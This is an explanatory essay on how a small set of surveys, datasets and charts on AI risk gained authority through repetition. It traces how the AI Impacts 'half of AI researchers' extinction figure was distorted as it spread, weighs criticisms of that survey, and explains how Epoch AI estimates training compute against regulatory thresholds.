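# How a few datasets and charts came to anchor the debate about AI risk

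## Reference figures in AI risk debates, and how claims gain authority by repetition

Many of the numbers in arguments about AI risk come from a small group of surveys, databases, forecasts and charts. A few organisations build and update these, and journalists, think tanks, officials and AI companies quote the results instead of gathering evidence themselves. A maintained dataset, survey series or chart that others use in this way is an *evidence compilation*, and the person or organisation that maintains it is its *curator*.

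Figures from these compilations often change as people pass them on. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, published a paper reporting that the length of software tasks leading AI models could complete had doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2024. A page about METR on Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, gives the result in nearly those terms, with "time horizons", the name for these task lengths, doubling every seven months. But the same page also contains the claim "AI capabilities double every 7 months". METR measured only one quantity on one family of tasks, and capabilities in general have no agreed unit, so it is unclear what doubling them would mean. Someone who saw only the shorter version could reasonably conclude that AI gets twice as good at law, medicine and persuasion every seven months.

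This doesn't show whether METR measured task length well, because people can cite a sound figure carelessly or a weak one accurately.

### The curators, and why so many people rely on so few

Four curators supply a large share of the figures. AI Impacts, which the researcher Katja Grace co-founded, collects evidence about when human-level AI might arrive and what it might do. It is best known for its surveys of AI researchers. Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who compiled data on hundreds of machine learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. It is now a nonprofit and says its main database covers more than 3,200 systems going back to 1950. It estimates many of these systems' *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

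Metaculus runs a website where anyone can sign up and make forecasts. Unlike Kalshi, it is not a prediction market. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, the site combines the individual forecasts on a question into a single *community prediction* that takes into account when people made them. When Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose, it reported over a million predictions on more than 6,000 questions and described its mission as building "epistemic infrastructure" (Metaculus, 2022). METR studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Donors fund METR, which says it has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models.

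This reliance is partly due to the work needed to produce the figures. Timing human experts on long tasks, or combing through hundreds of technical papers for hardware details, takes months, while copying the resulting number takes seconds. Few people writing a policy brief could redo the work, and the field is too young to have a statistical office or many rival datasets. AI Impacts describes public discussion of its subject as "highly fragmented and of limited credibility", which is roughly the problem all four set out to address.

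Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) counts 107 notable mentions in media and reports during 2025, twice the number for 2024. Markus Anderljung, policy director at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Epoch that it was among the organisations he cited most. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said it was probably the one he cited most of all. Epoch chose these testimonials for its own fundraising document, so they are not a random sample, but two others in the set show how its estimates become inputs to other organisations' forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, often took parameter values from Epoch's reports for its analysis of when advanced AI will arrive. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said that his group had used an Epoch index to set the rate of software progress in a forthcoming forecasting model.

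The curators also have ties to one another. METR funded a joint project with Epoch to build a test of long software tasks, and Epoch's January 2026 report listed Ajeya Cotra, who is on METR's technical staff, as a board member. These ties are not improper, and Epoch publishes its funders and conflicts of interest. They matter mainly when someone treats the two organisations as independent sources.

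### Three explanations for a number that turns up everywhere

A *citation cascade* occurs when people repeat a claim because others have, without checking its source. The repetition gives the claim more authority but adds no evidence. A *false consensus* is the appearance of wide independent agreement when the claims rest on few or overlapping sources. A *focal point* is a figure that people converge on because each expects the others to use it, even if they don't think it is the best one.

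A cascade and a false consensus look identical at first glance and can overlap, but each can occur without the other. If ten analysts carefully read the same survey and write ten accurate reports, no cascade has occurred, but readers who mistake the reports for ten separate findings will see a false consensus. A cascade occurs when people copy a claim from one another without reading the source, but if they all name the original survey, readers should be able to tell that the claim has only one source.

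The evidence for a cascade is mostly in footnotes, which show whether people cite the original source or each other. Copied mistakes are especially strong evidence, since two people who had both read the source would be unlikely to misstate it in the same way. Detecting a false consensus requires tracing each apparently separate claim back to its data and counting the distinct sources. The evidence for a focal point is that users know the figure's faults and keep it anyway, because a shared number lets them compare results or agree on a rule.

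### How sensible people copy a mistake

Informational cascades can form without laziness or bad faith. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who face the same decision one after another. Each has a private piece of evidence, or *signal*, and sees what earlier people chose but not their signals. A cascade begins when a person's best choice is to follow the others, whatever their own signal indicates.

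*An Information Cascade* (2010), a post on the blog The Noisy Channel, describes a classroom version with simple arithmetic, taken from a textbook by David Easley and Jon Kleinberg. An urn holds three marbles and is equally likely to contain two red and one blue or two blue and one red. Students come up one at a time, draw a marble, look at it privately, put it back and announce a guess about the majority colour. Each draw has a two in three chance of matching that colour. A student whose evidence is evenly balanced guesses the colour they drew.

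Suppose the urn is mostly red, but the first two students both draw blue marbles and guess "blue". If the second had drawn red, the evidence would have been balanced and the guess would have been "red", so the class can work out both draws from the two guesses. Each draw shifts the odds by a factor of two, so after two blue draws the urn is four times as likely to be mostly blue as mostly red. If the third student draws red, the odds fall only to two to one, and "blue" is still the sensible guess. The fourth student knows that the third would have said "blue" whatever the draw, so learns nothing from that guess and faces the same choice, as does every later student.

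With a mostly red urn, the first two students both draw blue with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. They both draw red with probability 4/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases their draws differ and cancel out, and the next two students start afresh. A cascade is therefore four times as likely to be right as wrong, so the chance of a wrong one is 1 in 5. After ten students there is less than a 2% chance that no cascade has begun. Guesses made after a cascade starts carry no information, so expanding the class to a thousand wouldn't improve its odds, and someone who hears a thousand students in a row say "blue" has only as much evidence as two draws would provide.

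If the students had shown their marbles instead, the class could have taken a majority vote of the draws. The difference is large:

| How the group decides | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| One student, using one draw | 67% |
| Long sequence of students who hear earlier guesses | 80% |
| Majority vote of 5 independent draws | 79% |
| Majority vote of 101 independent draws | 99.97% |

So a queue of any length does about as well as five people who never spoke to each other. The result is slightly worse in the original 1992 model, where an undecided person tosses a coin and the same signals lead to a wrong cascade 2 times in 7.

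One extension applies directly to curators. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of this research, considers a first mover whose signal is slightly better than everyone else's. If the first student is right 68% of the time instead of 67%, the second student defers even when holding a marble of the other colour, and so does the rest of the class. The group is then right 68% of the time, down from 80%, because it uses only the first student's signal. A public announcement of the same quality has the same effect. The survey also mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the senior judges from settling the matter early.

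If a source is right 95% of the time, people who defer to it will be right 95% of the time too, so deferring would serve them well. Epoch may well be that much more reliable than its readers on training compute. It is much less clear that any source has such an advantage in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

The model also depends on people having only a few options to choose from. If they can adjust their answers even slightly towards their private evidence, they reveal some of it and the group can go on learning. Metaculus users are closer to this case because they enter probabilities, while a journalist who either includes a number or leaves it out is closer to the students with the urn.

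Cascades in the model are easy to break. If the teacher draws a marble after a thousand guesses of "blue" and shows the class that it is red, the odds on blue drop to two to one, and the next student who draws red will consider both colors equally likely and say so. Conventions, by contrast, become sturdier the longer they run, because people gain from doing what others do, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out. This suggests that one could tell a cascade from a focal point by publishing a credible correction and observing how the figure's users respond. If they drop or amend the number, they had been relying on it for information, as in a cascade. If they accept the criticism but keep using the number because everyone else does, it was serving as a focal point. If they don't respond, they most likely never saw the correction.

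Real cascades can be harder to break than the urn version, since people care about their standing as well as about being right. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) argued that a claim about a risk seems more plausible the more often people hear it, partly because people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Some repeat the claim because they assume others know better, and some because they would lose approval by dissenting. Activists, companies or officials may start the process on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein thought such campaigns could also do good by forcing attention to long-neglected problems. For the harmful cases, one of their remedies was an easily accessible scientific database about risks. The AI curators have since built something close to this, but the result about slightly better-informed leaders suggests that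 the remedy may have its own hazard.

### Greenberg's map of a medical belief

The urn example shows that cascades are possible among reasonable people. The standard reference for evidence that they happen in technical literature is a medical study, Greenberg (2009), *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*. It examined the claim that beta amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and injures those muscles. Greenberg gathered every English-language paper in the PubMed index that addressed the claim and mapped which cited which. The network had 242 papers, 675 citations and 220,553 supporting *citation paths*, chains in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. Paths multiply quickly. If a paper cites five others and each of those cites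 five more, there are already 25 two-step paths.

Greenberg found three distortions. *Citation bias* was neglecting papers that refuted or weakened the claim. *Amplification* was the growth of apparent support through papers with no data on the question. *Invention* covered several ways of making evidence out of citation alone. His list, which First Things reproduced in *Abuse of Scientific Citations Lambasted in British Medical Journal*, includes "diversion", where an author cites real content but changes its meaning, and "transmutation", where a hypothesis comes to be presented as fact somewhere along the chain of citations. A "dead end" citation points to a paper with no content about the claim.

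Four supportive papers, all from one laboratory, drew 94% of the citations, and six papers with contrary data drew the other 6%, according to a summary in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. Two of the four supportive papers used the same data without citing each other. Three early papers that misdescribed what they cited had led to 7,848 supportive citation paths within ten years. The summary itself gets the disease wrong, saying the patients had Alzheimer's. Greenberg also obtained grant applications through the Freedom of Information Act and found the same distortions there, sometimes as part of the case for funding.

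This was one claim in one area of medicine, and distorted citation does not show that the claim is false. Later work suggests that the pattern occurs elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar map of 51 studies of lung surgery for patients whose bowel cancer had spread. Researchers in that network cited one another heavily, but only two of their citations went to an article that questioned the operation's effectiveness. In research on the health effects of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, *Selective citation in scientific literature* found that papers reporting harm were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than those reporting none. Inaccurate citations are also common. *MyCites* relays a check of 306 citations in ecology, in which 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the statement at all.

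Greenberg could compare about ten papers with original data and see which ones authors ignored. Many AI risk figures have only one original source. This difference probably matters, because with fewer rival results to neglect, amplification and changes of meaning are the likelier problems. Sceptical claims can spread this way as easily as alarming ones. AI Impacts lists 36 incoming links beneath its description of itself, and 28 of them carry one *Scientific American* headline, "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", sometimes reworded or translated into Chinese, Spanish, French or Hindi. One is the original and the other 27 appear to be copies, so counting headlines would overstate the number of separate objections to the survey.

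### What to ask of a reference figure

Four questions separate these possibilities in any particular case.

- What did the curator measure? The answer should include the population or set of tasks, the exact wording or unit, and the dates. "Software tasks, timed by human experts, 2019 to 2024" is an answer and "AI progress" is not.
- Who relayed it, and where did they get it? A relay that goes back to the data can catch an error. A relay that works from another relay usually can't, and it adds nothing to the number of sources.
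- What changed on the way? Missing error bars and conditions are the mildest case. A change in the thing measured, as from task length to capabilities, is more serious, and so is a change from estimate to fact.
- Did corrections travel as far as the claim? METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions notes on the limits of its time horizons and a correction to a modelling error, so the curator's side of the record exists. Whether it reached the people who quote the number is harder to establish. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that once a claim has become entrenched in a literature, authors' preference for citing in agreement works against attempts to criticise it. A published correction is therefore weak evidence that the figure's users have heard of it.

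## The AI Impacts survey and the claim about "half of AI researchers"

In the spring of 2023, several well-known writers told the public that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. The claim comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The often-quoted date of 2047 for human-level AI comes from the same survey. Both figures reflect answers that researchers gave, but AI Impacts asked about each subject in several ways, and other wordings produced quite different numbers.

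### Whom AI Impacts asked, and what

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues, whatever they work on. In the summer of 2022, it contacted a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. (The other half were assigned to a separate survey.) It received 738 responses, a 17% response rate. In October 2023, it added three conferences and a journal, found working addresses for 18,459 authors and heard from 2,778 of them, or 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in October 2025, almost two years after the preprint drew press coverage.

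The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It offered $50, because a pilot had shown that payment brought in substantially more responses. To keep the questionnaire short, no respondent saw all of it. The survey software chose some questions for each person at random, as well as the wording when a question had several versions. The people who answered any one version are therefore a random sample of everyone taking the survey at that point.

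Two kinds of question mentioned extinction. All respondents got the *outcome question*. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

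The other kind had three versions in 2023, and each respondent got one. All of them began "What probability do you put on" and named the same result, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause or the deadline:

- The *general version* asked about "future AI advances" causing this.
- The *control version* asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it.
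- The *100-year version*, new in 2023, was the general version with "within the next 100 years" added.

The table draws on the journal paper and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a results page that gives the means to one decimal place.

| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
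| Control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Outcome question, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

A median of 5% means that the middle respondent gave a 5% probability, not that 5% of experts expect extinction. The means are higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

The journal paper makes a small error in reporting these shares. In the abstract, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave "at least" a 10% chance, but in a passage in the body, between 41% and 51% gave a "greater than 10%" chance. For the control version, only "at least" can be right, since more than half of a group can't lie above its own median. Quite a few respondents probably answered exactly 10%, because people like round numbers, so the two phrases could describe noticeably different shares.

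The respondents were also fairly hopeful. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. The median probability of an "extremely good" outcome was 10%, twice that of an "extremely bad" one. Answers to the outcome question had been more pessimistic in 2022, when 48% of respondents gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance and the mean was 14%, though the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

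### How one survey produced both 2047 and 2116

In the survey, 1,714 people answered a question about when human-level AI (HLMI) would arrive, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another 774 answered a question about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

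The two dates are 69 years apart, and the gap also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022. They should nearly coincide, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the gap exists. They note that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and that people reached the FAOL question after considering specific jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. Thinking about a real surgeon may make full automation seem further off, though nobody has tested this by swapping the lead-in questions.

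A second framing effect appears in all the timing questions. Half of the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached by fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The median respondent in the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while the median respondent in the second group gave 50% only at 40 years.

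Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked how much the statistical method for combining such answers into one date affects the result. Each person supplies three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The survey team fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's points and then averaged the curves. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. In one bad case, the respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years and the curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski refitted the answers with curves that hit every point exactly, and the combined forecast hardly changed. The bad fits were a minority, and averaging mostly removed their effect.

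How people's answers are combined matters more. The survey team took the mean probability for each year. Adamczewski preferred the median, though he rated his confidence that this was an improvement as "very low". For the early years the mean is higher, because a few people expect rapid automation while most give probabilities near zero. Averaging the years that people named would not give a useful result, because the team recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years. Adamczewski also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers, giving them equal weight.

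| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Combination by Adamczewski | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same answers can yield 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending mostly on how one treats the tasks and occupations questions. (Adamczewski's recalculation for FAOL gives 2110 where the paper has 2116.) The merged figure, 2073, is a compromise between two groups who answered different questions, and it can make opinion look more settled than it was. Adamczewski defends merging them on the grounds that people will repeat a single number anyway, and that publishing two lets them pick the one they like.

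Papers that cite the survey seem to give the HLMI date more often than the FAOL date. In one check of the first twenty papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both, and the rest gave neither. The sample is tiny, but it fits the way people usually quote the survey. AI Impacts was more even-handed when it announced the 2023 results. It said the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by "1-5 decades", a range that covers the fall of 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL. But *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) had reported only the HLMI date, and remarked that leaving out FAOL made the figure biased.

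### How "half of AI researchers" spread

The extinction claim begins with that 2022 blog post. Grace reported a median of 10% on the control version, so about half of the people who got it answered 10% or more. She also reported that 48% gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" on the outcome question, and that another 25% put it at zero.

Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, made the figure prominent. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go* quotes Harris as saying, in a talk with his co-founder Aza Raskin, that 50% of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of humans going extinct "from our inability to control AI". That wording shows that the figure came from the control version. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, its founders presented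 the talk's slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations.

Harris had already described the people who answered one question in one survey as "AI researchers" in general, and had dropped the words about disempowerment. But AI Impacts had shortened the wording first. In the body of the 2022 post, Grace called the results a "chance of human extinction" and put the full wording in footnotes. The results page for 2023 also lists the questions under "Human extinction", although it prints them in full.

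*You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), an essay published in the *New York Times* on 24 March 2023, opened by comparing AI to an airliner that half of its engineers give a 10% chance of crashing. Unlike Harris in the talk, the essay kept the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", in brackets. But it described those surveyed as "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". The 738 respondents had written conference papers, and AI Impacts had not selected them for eminence or for working at leading companies. The essay also attributed the 10% to half of "those surveyed", although the figure came from the control version of the question, which 162 people answered. The essay's wording, which doesn't mention control, is closer to the general version. The median answer among the 149 people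 who got that version was 5%, so fewer than half of them can have answered 10% or more.

A month later the physicist Max Tegmark repeated the claim in *Time*, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023). He compared AI to an asteroid that half of all astronomers think has at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He left out the disempowerment clause, and the second time he mentioned the claim, he changed "half of AI researchers" to "half of all AI researchers". Tegmark and the *New York Times* essay both linked to the AI Impacts page, so a reader could have checked the claim against the data in a few minutes.

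Articles that took the claim second-hand made it harder to trace back to the survey. Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) took the sentence from the *New York Times* essay. Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* (2023) took it from the talk and reported that Harris and Raskin had discovered the view among AI researchers "they spoke to". This version left out the survey, so the claim appeared to rest on the two campaigners' conversations.

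The claim also circulated among people who work on AI risk. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, contrasted the calm public tone of machine learning researchers with the idea that "half of us think there's a 10+% chance" of their work causing an existential catastrophe. A commenter doubted that the survey data supported this. A later version appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* is more careful, using the 48% figure and quoting the "extremely bad" wording. But it calls the respondents conference "attendees" when they were authors, and gives their number as 738 when 559 answered that question.

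### New errors in January 2024

When the 2023 preprint appeared, many reporters led with the 5% median instead of the 10% threshold, and they made different mistakes.

Felton's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024) kept the disempowerment clause but reported the 5% medians for the general and 100-year versions as means. The actual means were about three times as high. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) said experts gave an "average estimate of 5%". "Average" can loosely mean the median, but most readers will take it as the mean. Felton also repeated the survey team's own mistake by quoting the preprint's "greater than 10 percent" sentence.

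Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* left out disempowerment and applied the 5% to AI becoming "uncontrollable" and wiping out humanity. The median was 10% on the version of the question that asked about loss of control. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority thought there was "a 5% chance", but 58% had given a chance of 5% or more. It also reported that nearly 58% agreed that AI "could trigger catastrophic consequences". Someone who answered 1% would presumably agree with that too, so the true share was probably larger.

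Several of these errors made researchers sound less worried than they were, which counts against the idea that reporters were all exaggerating in the same direction. Carelessness with statistical terms is enough to explain most of the mistakes. Dropping disempowerment is different, because it narrows a broad class of disasters to extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her late-2025 defence of the survey's methods, Grace concedes that simplifying the results to a "risk of extinction" can mislead. She thinks literal extinction may be a small part of what respondents had in mind, since some gave other kinds of catastrophe in write-in answers.

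### Whether too few people answered

The Swedish writer Mathias Sundin published one of the first rebuttals, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. AI Impacts had contacted 4,271 people in 2022, and 162 of them answered the question Harris quoted. Sundin called this a 4% response rate, too low to support any broad conclusion.

Sundin was wrong on the arithmetic. Grace replied that the other respondents had not skipped the question; the software never showed it to them. The number who answered therefore affects precision but introduces no bias of its own. With 162 randomly chosen respondents, 81 of whom answered 10% or more, the margin of error is plus or minus about 8 percentage points. When 661 people answered the same question in 2023, 51% gave an answer of 10% or more.

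A related worry is that people who found the topic silly gave up partway through. Grace answers that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, and she calculates that the median would still be 5% even if all the dropouts were at the unconcerned end. But the "half" claim dates from 2022, when only 73% finished. If everyone who started that year but didn't reach the outcome question would have given "extremely bad" less than a 10% chance, the 48% would fall to 36%. That assumption is extreme, and the 2023 result on the control version suggests that dropouts did not create the 2022 result.

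Sundin had a better point about selection. Harris and the others used the question with the higher median and ignored the rest. Sundin notes that in 2022, 20% of respondents gave at least even odds to an extremely good outcome and 9% to an extremely bad one. A campaigner for faster AI development could have quoted the same survey to argue the opposite. The choice of question mattered more in the 2023 survey, because the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance was still 51% on the control version but had dropped to 38% on the outcome question.

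### Who did not reply

About 85% of the people contacted didn't take part, which Grace points out is ordinary. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, with closer to 10% expected for mailings above 20,000, and a recent survey of AI researchers of similar size had a response rate of 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did its job competently, but not that the people who didn't respond agree with those who did, because who chooses to respond can bias the results even when the response rate is typical.

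Grace has several pieces of evidence against the common suspicion that people already worried about AI were more likely to answer. The invitation did not mention risk. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and they could have seen at most three pages, only the last of which mentioned human extinction. Only about 10% of respondents had thought "a great deal", the highest of five options, about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest evidence is that those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" also had a median of 5%, so the figure was not produced by those who had thought about it most.

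Removing enthusiasts doesn't correct for the absence of sceptics who declined to take part, though. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the questions and declined. In 2024 Grace gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of such research. She mentions that possibly 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, but she thinks the true share is lower and says the effect would be small in any case.

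In the 2023 survey, ten per cent of the non-respondents is about 1,570 people. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome would drop from 58% to 53%, and the median would not change. On the control version of the question, the share giving at least 10% would drop from 51% to about 47%, which most people would still call roughly half.

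A smaller difference across all the non-respondents would matter more. The median for everyone contacted would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have given 5% or more, compared with 58% of respondents. That gap is not large, and among respondents with at least twenty years in their field, the figure was 48%. A 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors found a median of 2% on a very similar question. So the 5% median is more sensitive to non-response than Grace's replies suggest, but the finding that concern is widespread is much less sensitive. If non-respondents were only half as likely as respondents to give 5% or more, a third of all the researchers contacted would still do so.

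Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in the same article that busy senior people ignore such emails, leaving a more junior sample. Authors with over 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. But 59% of those who did respond put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents, so their lower response rate probably changed the result little. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts left out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of AI. The FAQ doesn't address this objection, and no one knows how researchers who publish at those conferences would have answered.

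### Whether the questions encouraged alarm

Dietterich mainly complained that the survey was written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He singled out the questions that required respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which some researchers doubt. The outcome question includes that assumption and the three extinction versions do not, but its mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% on the extinction versions. If the assumption were inflating the results, the outcome question should have drawn the most pessimistic answers.

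However, this comparison supports Dietterich's broader case. When people had to spread 100% over five outcomes, good and bad, they put 9% on the worst. When the question was only about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was at least 1.5 times as high. Part of the difference may come from wording, since some people might class disempowerment as merely "on balance bad". But asking about one frightening outcome by itself probably also pushes answers up somewhat.

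Humans losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so the question about loss of control should get lower probabilities than the general question. It got higher ones in both 2022 and 2023. Grace suggested in 2022 that this might be an accident, since different people answered each question and the median respondent was close to the divide between those who answered 5% and those who answered 10%. The order was the same in 2023 with much larger groups, which makes chance a less plausible explanation. Naming a cause may make the disaster easier to picture. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey didn't specify how extinction would come about. The higher answers to the loss-of-control question suggest that specifying a mechanism might have raised the numbers.

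Grace replies that the survey covers many other topics. Half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction, and the median answer was at least 5% on all four questions. That answers the charge that the questionnaire is a long argument for doom. It is less effective against the complaint that small changes in wording shift the results. Grace and her colleagues accept that point and report the effect in their paper.

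Some critics attributed the framing to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on catastrophic risks from AI. Grace says that funding for the survey has been easy to find, so she has no reason to please anyone, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if she wanted to introduce it. This is a fairly convincing argument that the funding didn't bias the answers. The funding may still have influenced the choice of subject, since funders who cared mainly about labour rights, for example, would presumably have commissioned different questions.

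### What the guesses are worth

Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and Grace largely agrees on this point. The journal paper warns that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", which Gizmodo quoted. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts shows that the respondents as a group had no settled view of when human-level AI will arrive.

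Untrained people also seem to handle small probabilities badly. In a study that Grace and her colleagues cite, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning. Grace doubts that AI researchers who typed 5% meant something so tiny, because many others typed 10% or 50%, and it would be odd for all of those to be mistakes too. People who had thought more about AI's social impacts also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. So the respondents probably meant roughly what they wrote, though their estimates could still be wrong.

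Her main defence is that the survey measures opinion. People used to claim that nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and thousands of answers show that was false. She adds that governments will act on somebody's guesses anyway, so they might as well know what researchers think. These arguments justify quoting the survey as evidence of concern within the field, but they don't support the airliner comparison, which makes the 10% sound like an estimate from engineers who know the aircraft.

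These numbers are also old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the FAQ lists the results as "coming soon", and they don't appear to have come out since. When AlexChalk (2025) asked on a forum in July 2025 for newer evidence, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, he or she knew only of the existing waves and the 2019 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods published in April, still gives HLMI by 2047 as the survey's result, with a caution about framing. That date moved thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, so the 2023 answers may be a poor guide to what AI researchers expect in late 2026.

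## Epoch AI's training-compute data and the legal thresholds

Epoch AI's main quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is easier to check in principle than a survey answer about 2047, which nobody can check yet, because the number is definite and the company that ran the computers knows roughly what it is. But the leading companies mostly stopped publishing it around 2023, so Epoch has to estimate it for the models people care about most. Meanwhile, policymakers in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento chose the same quantity to decide which models to regulate.

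On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. Most of the models it released in 2026 fell below the threshold in California's law.

### Estimating the number of operations

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a language model, two facts are enough for a decent estimate: the number of *parameters*, the adjustable values inside the model, and the number of *tokens*, the words and word fragments it processes in training. The usual rule is:

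training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. Training also needs a second pass, backwards through the model, to work out how each parameter should change. That takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

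OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 6 gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI reported 3.14 × 10²³ in its paper, so the shortcut is almost exact in this case.

The formula for estimating training compute can also give a badly wrong result if someone uses the wrong parameter count. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters should be counted. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Someone who used the total by mistake would get 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and well over the European Union's legal threshold of 10²⁵.

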